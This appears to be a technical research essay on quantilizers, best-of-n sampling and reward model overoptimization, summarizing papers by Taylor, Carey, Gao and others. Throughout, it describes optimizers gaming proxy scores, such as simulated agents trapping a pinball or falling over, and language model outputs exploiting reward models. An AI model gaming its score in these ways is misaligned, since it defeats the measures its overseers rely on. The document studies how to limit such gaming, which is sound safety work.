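Raemon's post anticipates this objection. Reviewers may not recognize a harmful plan, and they may have to read a huge number of plans before finding a good one. One commenter thought the second problem was manageable. Finding a good plan takes about 7 bits of information if 1% of plans are good, and about 33 bits if one in ten billion is. A system trained on human judgements might supply those bits, although the commenter later guessed that the requirement was between 1,000 and 100,000 bits. Another commenter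 asked how this could work if judging a plan takes ten hours. At that rate, one reviewer would need about 11 million years to judge ten billion plans. The first commenter replied that reviewers could compare bad plans with each other, so the system could improve before anyone saw a good one.

The reviewers' mistakes also matter more when good plans are rare. Suppose they approve every good plan and one in every million bad plans. If 1% of plans are good, they approve about 10,000 good plans for each bad one. If one plan in ten billion is good, the same reviewers approve about 10,000 bad plans for each good one.

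### Making the claim testable

Anyone who claims that most successful plans are dangerous needs to specify the task, the system that produces the plans, its instructions, and the sampling method, rather than just refer to "a random plan". They also need to define success and harm separately, and say whether people review the plan before carrying it out. If the plan includes another AI system, the definition of harm has to cover what that system does.

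People who argue that most high-scoring outcomes are dangerous should estimate what share of successful plans are harmful and how that share changes with task difficulty. Nobody can safely test this by carrying out plans for whole-brain emulation, but researchers can give a system harder and harder tasks in a sandbox, where harmful plans do no real damage. If harmful shortcuts work equally often at every level of difficulty, a tenfold drop in the rate of safe successes should raise the odds that a successful plan is harmful tenfold. If the odds stay flat, harmful successes are becoming rarer as fast as safe ones, and the case for extrapolating to superhuman tasks is weaker.

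## Quantilizers draw at random from the top fraction

If the share of harmful plans depends on where the plans come from, a designer can start from a source that rarely produces harmful ones and limit how far selection departs from it. Jessica Taylor designed the quantilizer to do this and presented it at an AAAI-16 workshop. Her motivating example is an agent that tries to make money on the stock market and causes a crash because its score doesn't penalize crashes.

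### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by proxy score and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution's probability. It then picks one of these at random, each with probability proportional to its base probability.

Suppose a person would take action A 5% of the time, B 10%, C 35% and D 50%, and the actions score 10, 8, 5 and 1. If q is 20%, the top fraction contains all of A and B plus 5 of C's 35 percentage points. Dividing each part by 20% shows that the quantilizer chooses A 25% of the time, B 50%, C 25% and D never. A maximizer would always choose A, but the quantilizer chooses B twice as often as A because the person would.

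When q is 100%, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, the agent becomes a maximizer limited to actions that the base distribution can produce.

MIRI presents the design as a precise form of *satisficing*, which means accepting any option that passes some threshold. Plain satisficing doesn't specify which of these options the agent takes, so it could still take the highest-scoring one. In a quantilizer, the base distribution determines how likely each option in the top fraction is to be chosen. People hardly ever try to lower cancer rates by spreading another fatal disease, so a quantilizer with human behaviour as its base distribution would rarely do so either, even if the plan scored well.

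### The limit on hidden costs

In the example with four actions, A and B both become five times likelier, and no action can gain more than that when q is 20%. If P(x) is an outcome's base probability and Q(x) is its probability under the quantilizer, then

Q(x) ≤ P(x) / q.

The factor 1/q is the quantilizer's *probability cap*, the most by which it can multiply the base probability of any outcome.

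Now suppose each outcome has a hidden cost c(x), which the score leaves out and which is never negative. The average cost is the sum of each outcome's cost times its probability, so the cap limits it too:

Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ P(x)c(x).

A quantilizer with q at 10% therefore causes at most 10 times the average hidden harm of the base distribution, and one with q at 1% causes at most 100 times. This holds even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is. But the limit is relative, so it offers little assurance of safety if the base distribution is already dangerous.

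The same inequality applies to the typicality claim. Let c(x) be 1 for a bad outcome and 0 otherwise, so the average of c is the probability of a bad outcome. If a share b of the base distribution is bad, then at most b/q of the top fraction is bad. A designer who knows that b is far smaller than q can therefore conclude, without inspecting any high-scoring outcomes, that the typicality claim is false for that fraction.

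In the million-plan example, b is 0.001%.

| q | Probability cap | Chance of an exploit | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.001% | 50.5 | 50.4 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.01% | 54.5 | 54.5 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.1% | 95.0 | 94.9 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% | 95.1 | 94.1 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 10% | 95.5 | 85.5 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 100% | 100 | 0 |

The average true value is highest when q is 1%, where the top fraction contains every excellent plan and no ordinary ones. Making q smaller adds at most five points to the average score, and exploits make up a growing share of the top fraction. The chance of drawing an exploit equals the limit b/q in every row because the exploits have the highest scores. If they ranked lower, the chance would be lower in some rows.

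### Why no other method does better

A quantilizer keeps the average hidden cost within 1/q times the base average for any non-negative cost. Taylor proved that no other method with this guarantee has a higher average proxy score.

The proof first shows that any method that respects the limit for every possible cost must keep every outcome within the probability cap. If a method made some outcome more than 1/q times likelier, and all the hidden cost lay in that outcome, the method's average cost would exceed the limit. The proof then finds the highest average score under the cap by giving the top-scoring outcome as much probability as the cap allows, then the next one, and so on until the total reaches 100%, which is what a quantilizer does.

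The first step works only because the cost could be anything, including one that puts all the harm in the outcome the method favours most. A designer who knows something about the cost can do better. For example, a designer who knew that every plan scoring 100 was an exploit could draw only from the plans scoring 95 and never get an exploit.

A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory post, thinks this theorem is the important part of Taylor's work. It suits designers who can specify a policy they know is safe but know almost nothing about the cost function except that it isn't negative. A commenter on Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) is less impressed by such optimality proofs, because nearly every way of restraining an optimizer is optimal for some worst-case problem. The theorem is a reason to prefer quantilizers only if its worst case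 resembles the designer's situation.

If it does, some natural compromises fail badly. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers agents that maximize a weighted sum of the proxy score and similarity to human behaviour. Such an agent still picks a single action. When actions form a continuum, each has a base probability of zero, so the worst-case harm from always taking the same one has no limit.

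### When the scorer underrates some outcomes

Taylor's guarantee requires the hidden cost to be non-negative, so the scorer can overrate outcomes but not underrate them. Carey worked out what happens without that assumption. He writes the true value as the proxy score plus an *implicit reward*, which is the error X with its sign reversed, and assumes that this reward averages at least −k across people's demonstrations. The idea is that a teacher who leaves something out of the instructions should at least demonstrate it properly.

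If the implicit reward is never more than some number c, where c is zero or positive, the quantilizer's average true value is at least

E_Q[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q,

where E_Q[U] is its average proxy score. No other method has a better guarantee in this setting. But the guarantee weakens quickly as c grows, since each point of c takes away 99 points when q is 1%. In the million-plan example, where k is 0.001, the guaranteed average is 94.9 if the scorer never underrates a plan. If it might underrate plans by as much as one point, the guaranteed average drops to about −4.

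Hidden benefits can cancel hidden harms in the base distribution's average. Suppose half of a person's ordinary actions each do 1,000 points of good that the score misses, and the other half each do 1,000 points of harm that it also misses. The average is zero, so the actions look harmless overall. If the harmful half scores slightly higher, a quantilizer with q at 50% chooses only from that half and does 1,000 points of harm every time. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to be very good or very bad.

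With no upper limit on the implicit reward, the demonstrations give a quantilizer no guarantee. If there is no lower limit either, only exact imitation has a guarantee. Carey also considers cases where hidden harm has a limit but hidden benefit does not. In these cases, either maximizing the score or imitating gives the best guarantee, depending on the numbers, and a quantilizer in between gives a weaker one.

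Quantilizers therefore suit scorers that can badly overrate an outcome but can hardly underrate one. An automated software test might qualify if cheating programs can pass it and working programs rarely fail. This assumption about scoring errors is much harder to defend for actions with large long-term effects that the score leaves out, because those effects could be good or bad.

### Three simulated tasks

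Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulations, using recordings of human play as the base distribution. In each, he gave the agent a proxy and used the true reward only for evaluation.

| Task | Proxy score | True reward | What the maximizer did | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill | 901 |
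| Hopper | Average forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

The quantilizers were neural networks trained to predict a player's moves, using only the top fraction of the recordings ranked by proxy score. This fraction, q, ranged from 50% down to 1%. A plain imitator learned from all the recordings, and the maximizers used standard reinforcement learning on the proxy.

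All three maximizers got high proxy scores and low true rewards, and the quantilizers beat them on every task. The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, only the one with q at 1% did substantially better than the imitator, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse. The paper's abstract says that quantilization "outperforms baselines" on these tasks, which overstates the results if imitation counts as a baseline.

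Quantilizers did best in Hopper, even though Carey's theorem gave them a guarantee only in Video Pinball, because the penalty there could only lower the true reward. One likely reason is a shortage of data. The top 1% contained about 38 recordings in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball, and a network can't learn much from four games. Carey also notes that the guarantee covers an ideal quantilizer, which a trained network only approximates from a sample.

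These are small experiments from 2019, and they provide little evidence about quantilizers built from modern language models. But they show why outperforming a maximizer isn't enough to make a quantilizer worth using. Imitation also avoids gaming the score and is simpler, so a quantilizer has to outperform imitation too.

### Is a quantilizer just a maximizer with a short output?

The blogger itaibn0 argued that quantilizers are a failure because they amount to controlling an AI system by restricting its output, an old idea that MIRI had already found unsatisfactory. According to itaibn0, a quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect maximizer whose strategy must fit into log₂(1/q) bits, give or take a constant. That is about 6.6 bits when q is 1% and about 20 bits when q is one in a million.

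If short strategies have enough weight, the best strategy that fits into n bits makes up a share of roughly 2⁻ⁿ of all strategies, so a quantilizer with q at roughly 2⁻ⁿ will do at least as well. Conversely, a maximizer limited to slightly more than n bits can probably match the quantilizer by using a random number generator to list strategies in a fixed order. About one in every 2ⁿ of them is in the top 2⁻ⁿ by score, so one will probably appear early enough for its position to fit into slightly more than n bits, and the maximizer only has to output that position.

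Equal scores don't imply equal danger, though. In the second half of the argument, the maximizer picks the best of a limited number of random candidates. If it draws 100 of the million plans, its risk of choosing an exploit is about 0.1%, the same as the quantilizer's with q at 1%. This maximizer is safer than an unrestricted one because its candidates come from a trusted source.

The first half of itaibn0's objection assumes a different source of strategies, with a rich language in which a few bits can mean "run this program" and a base distribution that gives short strategies a lot of weight. In the earlier example with 101 working plans, a maximizer with 20 bits of output could always choose the lethal shortcut, whereas a quantilizer drawing from the engineers' working proposals would choose it about 5% of the time. The objection is a good one against quantilizers that draw from all writable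 strategies, so a small q is not a safety measure on its own, but it doesn't apply to quantilizers that draw on human behaviour.

Gillen describes quantilizers as a way to limit an agent's optimization power, measured in bits. Under one proposed measure of intelligence, an agent is more intelligent when fewer random policies outperform it. If those policies are drawn from the base distribution, a quantilizer's intelligence is the logarithm of 1/q, so setting q caps its optimization power directly. If the base distribution consists of human actions, Gillen suggests picturing a quantilizer with q at 0.1% as roughly as intelligent as a one-in-a-thousand person, but warns against relying on this comparison too much.

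*Quantilizers and Generative Models* similarly argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it draws from to exactly the extent that it is more powerful. The million-plan example partly supports this. With q at 1%, exploits and excellent plans both become 100 times more likely. But exploits are still rare, so most designers would accept the trade-off unless an exploit could be catastrophic. The essay also rightly objects to the amount of computation required. Finding one outcome in the top fraction by random sampling takes about 1/q attempts, so with a q of one in a million, each decision takes about a million attempts.

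### When the top fraction is badly placed

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, looked at how hidden costs might be distributed among high-scoring actions. Quantilizers work best if many actions have a high score and a low cost, and only a thin tail has a higher score and a huge cost. Even then, the top fraction fills up with mediocre actions if q is too large, as in the million-plan example at 10%, and only the high-cost tail remains if q is too small, as at 0.001%. If high scores always come with high costs, the proxy is terrible and no value of q helps.

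Armstrong's alternative chooses among actions whose scores are within a set percentage of the maximum, regardless of how common they are. This excludes mediocre actions, but it is more likely than quantilizing to leave only harmful ones. In the million-plan example, drawing from plans within 5% of the top score gives a 0.1% chance of an exploit, while drawing from those within 4% makes an exploit certain. The rule also sets no fixed limit on how much it can raise an action's probability, because the actions near the maximum may be extremely rare in the base distribution.

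He also suggests arranging the task so that a safe, high-scoring action exists. If the goal is to make one paperclip, the designer can cap the score at one paperclip and leave metal and simple tools within reach. There should then be many safe ways to get nearly the maximum score. People have to judge whether a safe way exists, which is easy for a paperclip but harder for a task that nobody knows how to do.

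A reader of *Explained simply quantilizers* worried that a superintelligent system might fill the top fraction with thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous action. The reply was that the candidates come from a model of what trusted people would do, not from the system. If those people would take an action one time in a million, splitting it into a thousand versions leaves the total probability at one in a million.

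That reply assumes that the people in the base distribution don't change their behaviour in response to the selection. Suppose a school hires at random from teachers whose students' test scores are above some threshold. Good teachers may be confident of passing and carry on as before, but weaker ones have a reason to teach to the test. If many do, the average error in the base distribution grows, and so does the limit on hidden cost.

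### Choosing q

Gillen thinks it is a bad idea to choose q by deciding how much hidden cost is tolerable, because nobody knows the cost function or how much cost is too much. A designer can, however, measure how reliable the score is in ordinary cases.

Taylor had already shown how to use that information. If the score is off by at most k on average under the base distribution, and we assume the worst about where the errors are, the best policy is a quantilizer whose q maximizes E_Q[U] − k/q, or doing nothing if that is better than the quantilizer's guarantee.

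For the million plans, the guaranteed average is about 50 + (0.45 − k)/q when q is between 1% and 100%. If k is below 0.45, the guarantee rises as q shrinks to 1%, then falls below that. If k is above 0.45, the best q is 100%, which means plain imitation. The true value of k in the example is only 0.001, so the best q is 1%.

An audit can give a usable estimate of k if errors have a known maximum size. If an auditor checks n random plans and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in n plans contain one. If an error can't exceed 100 points, k is then below 300/n, so about 670 clean plans would justify setting q at 1%. If an error could be as large as a million points, justifying the same q would require nearly seven million clean plans. Ordinary auditing can therefore hardly support using a quantilizer when failures could be catastrophic.

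Gillen's proposal, *soft optimization*, extends Taylor's approach to an agent that is unsure what people value. The agent assigns a probability to each of a range of possible value functions. It also has a *generalization bound*, an upper limit on how wrong those probabilities are on average in ordinary cases. The easiest way to get this bound is to test the probabilities on labelled examples not used in training. Selection can multiply the average error by up to 1/q, so the agent works out which value functions remain possible at each level of selection. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case. An agent that knows people's values better can use a smaller q.

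The result is often a quantilizer. But sometimes the best policy also leaves out the very top of the ranking, where the estimates are too noisy. A reader of *Explained simply quantilizers* similarly suggested drawing from the 85th to the 95th percentile instead of the top 10%. In the million-plan example, skipping the top 0.001% would remove every exploit. But under Taylor's assumptions, skipping the top gains nothing, because the probability cap is the same, the average score is lower, and the hidden cost could just as well be in the lower band.

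How well soft optimization works depends on how tight the generalization bound is. Gillen cites a theoretical bound of about 16% for a classifier of handwritten digits whose real error rate was probably 1.8%. Someone relying on a bound that loose would make q about nine times larger than necessary to keep k/q the same, and would lose much of the benefit of selection.

One commenter worried that someone will always be tempted to let the agent optimize slightly harder. Each step adds little risk, and people may notice only afterwards that they have gone too far. Gillen accepted this but hoped that a q derived from theory would be less tempting to change than one set by hand. That seems optimistic when a company's competitors use a smaller q.

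### Quantilizers built from language models

A language model is a convenient base distribution because anyone running it can draw as many samples as they like. Commenters on *Explained simply quantilizers* describe how to build a quantilizer from one. The designer samples many outputs from a model they trust, scores them with a reward model and finds the cutoff score for the top fraction. The system then keeps sampling until an output beats that cutoff. Best-of-n sampling is a simpler approximation. One commenter thought such a quantilizer shouldn't be hard to build but would probably perform too poorly to compete. They also suggested using a model from before any reinforcement learning, since training against a score may already have made exploits common.

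LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page last edited in December 2024, still calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a practical design. Recent work on language models uses related ideas. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) trains a model on how each output's reward ranks among the original model's own outputs, rather than on the raw reward. Ranks run from 0 to 1, which limits the effect of an extreme reward. If training with a KL penalty of strength β reaches its theoretical optimum and β is small, no output becomes more than about 1/β times likelier than under the original model. A β of 0.01 gives nearly the same cap as a quantilizer with q at 1%, but the boost to an output's probability grows gradually with its rank, whereas a quantilizer excludes everything below the top fraction.

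*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examines methods that leave the model unchanged and select among its outputs. One of them, *soft best-of-n*, draws n candidates and picks one at random, with better odds for higher scores. Its settings range from giving every candidate an equal chance to always picking the highest scorer.

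## Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest score among a few

Best-of-n sampling draws n outcomes from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score, so it maximizes over a small random sample. It is simpler than a quantilizer because it needs no cutoff score. When n is 1, it samples from the base distribution, and as n grows, it approaches the highest-scoring outcome that the distribution can produce.

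### How far n draws move the distribution

Suppose no two outcomes have the same score, and give each outcome a percentile u between 0 and 1 according to its rank in the base distribution. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's percentile:

n·uⁿ⁻¹.

A single draw has a density of 1 at every percentile, so the winner's density at a percentile is also the factor by which selection multiplies the base probability of an outcome there. This factor is largest at the very top, where it equals n. Best-of-n therefore has a probability cap of n, the same as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, and Taylor's limit on hidden costs applies to both. The cap also follows directly from the sampling, because an outcome can win only if it is drawn, and n draws make that at most n times as likely as a single draw does.

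The KL divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹), or ln n + (n − 1) ln u, over the new distribution. The average of ln u there is −1/n, so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 100 this is 3.6 nats, about one nat less than the 4.6 of a quantilizer with q at 1%.

This formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Researchers had long treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Selection can at most make the better output certain, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when the n draws are unlikely to include the same output twice, as with long answers from a language model. Tied scores also lower the true divergence. In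 the million-plan example, where thousands of plans tie at 95, best-of-100 has a divergence of about 2.3 nats.

Best-of-100 and a quantilizer with q at 1% have equal caps but behave differently. The quantilizer always picks from the top 1%. Best-of-100 does so only 63% of the time, because often none of its hundred draws is in the top 1%. Its pick is still in the top 5% more than 99% of the time.

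| n | Chance of an exploit | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 50.5 | 50.4 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 54.3 | 54.3 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 78.5 | 78.4 |
| 600 | 0.6% | 94.9 | 94.3 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 95.5 | 86.0 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 98.2 | 34.9 |

For the million plans, the best n is about 600, which gives nearly the same average true value as the quantilizer with q at 1% but six times the risk of an exploit. Best-of-n needs many draws to be fairly sure of finding an excellent plan, and each draw is another chance to find an exploit.

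### The gold-model experiments

The true value in the table rises and then falls as n grows. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) looked for this pattern in language models. Measuring the true value with people would have taken a huge number of human judgements, so they used the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the true value instead. The gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers held back a tenth of the labels for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3-series language models against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

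The gold score usually rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score over the starting model fitted these curves:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d).

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α describes how quickly optimization produces gains at first, and β how quickly those gains disappear. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

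On the best-of-n curve, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The divergence grows with the logarithm of n, so reaching that point takes far more samples than reaching the peak. If the peak were at n = 400, or about 5 nats, the gain would return to zero at about 20 nats, where n is about 1.3 billion. On this curve, someone who uses ten times the best n loses some of the improvement but still does better than the base model.

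Larger proxy models gave better gold scores, and the constants changed smoothly with size. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimize. A model can change in many ways that don't affect the score, and a small, targeted change can affect it a lot. When they plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked similar, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

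Gao and colleagues also added a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but made no measurable difference to the gold score. Its effect was like stopping the training early. They warned that this result might depend heavily on the training settings, most of which they had left at their defaults.

They interpret α as mostly reflecting regressional error and β as mostly reflecting extremal error. Normally distributed regressional error would slow the rise in the gold score without reversing it, so they attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped improving the answers.

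The pattern also appears in systems without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality and fitted the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train a language model directly on preferences. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the fit is weak evidence for the exact formula.

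These experiments are weaker evidence for the typicality claim than they may appear, because they track average quality, which can fall from its peak while most of the selected answers remain acceptable. On the other hand, the gold model only imitated human judgement, so any mistake it shared with the proxies counted as quality. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and cautioned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

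### Does true value turn only once?

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* offers a theorem to explain the shape of these curves. It covers methods in which increasing a single parameter, such as n in best-of-n, steadily shifts probability towards higher scores. If the true reward is bounded and never negative, its average changes direction at most once as the parameter increases, so it could keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

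As stated, the theorem is too general. Suppose we add to the million-plan example a brilliant kind of plan that makes up one in a billion draws, scores 101 and has a true value of 100. The average true value now changes direction twice as n grows. It rises from about 50 at n = 1 to about 94 at n = 600, falls to nearly 0 at n = 1,000,000, where exploits win almost every time, and then climbs to nearly 100 at n = 10 billion, where a brilliant plan almost always turns up. The theorem's conclusion holds for best-of-n if true value changes direction at most once as the score percentile rises. This is plausible for a scorer that is reliable up to some point and misleading beyond it, but it is an assumption about the true values, which the designer can't see.

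The paper's first experiment builds in that assumption. A small language model wrote 60,000 responses to one prompt, and a reward model scored them. The researchers made the proxy equal to the true reward everywhere except in a top band, where the true reward fell as the proxy rose. With the band set at the top 5%, a well-tuned softer method got about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from about n = 50 onwards. Such a small band matters because best-of-n becomes more likely to pick from it as n grows. A single draw has a 5% chance of landing in the band, but the best of 14 draws lands there more than half the time, and the best of 50 does so 92% of the time.

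The second experiment used trained proxies, and a gold model again supplied the true reward. Each proxy was trained on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs, and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, stronger selection first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In others, selection lowered the true reward from the start, so it was best not to select at all.

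### Softer selection and how to tune it

The softer method in these experiments was soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n candidates at random, weighting each by e^(λU), where U is its score. If three candidates score 1, 2 and 3 and λ is 1, their chances of being picked are about 9%, 24% and 67%. A larger λ brings the method closer to ordinary best-of-n.

Softer selection helps when there are a few exploits and many legitimate candidates that score nearly as well. A draw of 10,000 from the million plans has about a 10% chance of including an exploit, which ordinary best-of-n would always pick. The draw also includes about 100 excellent plans. With λ at 0.2, the exploit has only 2.7 times the weight of each excellent plan, so the overall chance of choosing an exploit falls from about 10% to about 0.3%, and the average true value rises from 86 to about 94. If exploits outnumbered the excellent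 plans, softer selection would mostly choose exploits too.

To set the dial, the paper proposes an algorithm called HedgeTune. It takes a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and looks for the point where turning the dial further no longer changes the average true reward. For best-of-n, that is the n at which

∫ V(u)(1 + n ln u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0,

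where V(u) is the average true value at percentile u and the integral runs from 0 to 1. The term 1 + n ln u is positive in roughly the top 1/n of the ranking and negative below it. Raising n therefore helps as long as the outcomes in about the top 1/n are better, on a weighted average, than the outcomes below them.

HedgeTune needs samples of the true reward, which the paper acknowledges as its main limitation. The paper suggests collecting them once, from a language model acting as judge or from a reward model too expensive for everyday use. That only replaces the proxy with a better proxy, and the algorithm will tune n to fit any errors the two share. The sample must also be large, because the best n depends on the highest-ranked responses. If someone labels 10,000 random responses to test whether n = 1,000 is too high, only about ten of them will be in the top thousandth.

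### Coverage and the cost of a large n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much best-of-n can lose in the worst case. They compare it with an ideal policy and measure how well the base distribution covers that policy's outputs. The *coverage coefficient*, C, is the average ratio of an output's probability under the ideal policy to its base probability, taken over the ideal policy's outputs. A policy that draws evenly from the best 1% of outputs has a C of 100. Once n is somewhat larger than C, the shortfall in true reward is at most about

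R·C/n + √(n·ε²),

ignoring constants and logarithms. R is the highest possible reward, and ε² is the scorer's average squared error on outputs from the base distribution.

The first term shrinks as n grows, because more draws are more likely to include a good output. The second grows because, under the probability cap, selection can multiply the average squared error by up to n. If we divide the scores in the million-plan example by 100, ε² is 0.00001. The second term is then about 0.03 at n = 100 and 1 at n = 100,000, which is large enough to allow a complete loss of value. The actual loss from exploits at n = 100 is only about 0.001. The formula gives a higher figure because it allows for errors arranged in the most harmful way.

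Huang and colleagues construct such cases, in which the loss grows with the square root of n. They also show that even with the best choice of n, the worst-case shortfall of best-of-n shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), while that of the best possible method shrinks in proportion to ε. If ε is 0.001, the shortfalls are roughly 0.01 and 0.001. Best-of-n does nearly as well as any method under a stricter condition, that no output is more than a fixed number of times as likely under the ideal policy as in the base distribution.

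Their alternative sets the strength of selection independently of the number of samples. It weights each outcome in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, and gives outcomes below the cutoff zero weight. A parameter β fixes the cutoff and limits how much more likely any outcome can become, regardless of n. In the million-plan example, with scores divided by 100 and β at 0.0045, the cutoff falls at the score of the ordinary plans, and the chance of an exploit is about 0.11%. Extra samples only make the method follow these weights more closely, so a designer could draw 100,000 plans and still face a risk far below the 63% of best-of-n.

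In experiments on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell, while the new method's rose and then stayed roughly level. But the designer has to choose β, and the best value depends on C and ε², which are usually unknown.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block criticized that method in *From Curiosity to Caution* (April 2026) as too conservative because it holds back every unusual output, whether or not the scorer is likely to be wrong about it. (Block worked on both papers.) Their own method, *caution*, lowers each answer's score according to how unfamiliar the answer is. They train a small network on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of each one. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike those it has seen, so its error measures unfamiliarity. The system subtracts a multiple of this error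 from each score and picks the answer with the highest result. This is a form of *pessimism*, which means assuming the worst where an estimate is uncertain.

They tested the method on answers from a language model with 3 billion parameters, with n ranging from 1 to 512. The prediction network had trained only on GSM8K, not on the other two sets of problems, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

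| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Familiarity only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both (caution) | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

Yu and colleagues report a 15.5% relative improvement on GSM8K over the reward model's final accuracy, comparing caution at its best n with ordinary best-of-n at its worst. The difference is still large when both methods use n = 512, at 9.6 percentage points, but it is only 3.3 points when each method uses its best n.

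On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked better than combining it with the penalty. On BigBench-Hard, 98% of the answers the reward model chose from 512 candidates were wrong. If a wrong answer counts as bad, the typicality claim was true for these high-scoring answers, and softer selection by the same scores would have helped little.

Two of their examples suggest that the improvement comes from caution favouring answers that look normal, which helps when normal answers tend to be right. In one word problem, the answer the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format, and caution moved it to 996th place. In another problem, caution moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. But caution would also penalize a correct but original answer, and it would do little against an exploit that is common in ordinary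 outputs.

The method needs a prediction network that is accurate, but not too accurate. Versions that predicted the reward model's representations more accurately were slightly worse at choosing answers, apparently because they also predicted the representations of unfamiliar answers well. Replacing the reward model's representations with a random network's removed most of the benefit.

### Can a designer choose a safe n in advance?

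The most direct attempt to do so is by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, who ask how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the system learns about them only from M comparisons. If K is the KL divergence from the base distribution, the average gain in true reward is at most about

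σ√(2 · min(K, ln(pM))),

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds ln(pM), the data can't support any further gain, so the designer could in principle set K before optimizing anything.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Each proxy's highest gold score grew roughly with the square root of ln M, as predicted, but growth proportional to ln M fitted almost as well, with an R² of 0.990 against 0.992 in the main experiment. They also found the best n in each case from the gold scores, so they confirmed how the peak height grows without showing that the theory can be used to find the peak.

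The theory also leaves a wide range of possible limits on n. The highest gain proved achievable uses ln(p√(2M)), which is about half of ln(pM) when M is large. With 300,000 comparisons and p set to 1, the two limits correspond to an n of about 2,100 and an n of about 800,000. Nobody knows the right p for a real model, and a smaller p lowers both. More importantly, the theory only accounts for errors that come from having too little data. If the people or programs labelling the comparisons favor an exploit, more comparisons train the proxy to score it higher more reliably.

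No formula can avoid this problem using proxy scores alone. Suppose two designers each have the million plans with the usual scores of 50, 95 and 100. The plans scoring 95 are excellent for the first designer and exploits for the second. The designers can't tell these cases apart without checking true values, so any rule that doesn't use true values gives both the same n. At n = 100, the first designer gets an excellent plan 63% of the time, and the second gets an exploit at least that often. Choosing a safe n therefore requires some knowledge of true value or an assumption about it.

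Modest knowledge can be enough if someone can recognize a bad output. One approach is to audit the base distribution, as with a quantilizer. If 30,000 random outputs are all acceptable, the auditor can be 95% confident that the probability cap limits the risk at n = 100 to about 1% for any scorer. Another approach is to run best-of-100 sampling 300 times and check only the winners. If all of them are acceptable, the auditor can be 95% confident that the risk is below about 1%. This takes a hundredth of the checking, but the result holds only for that scorer.

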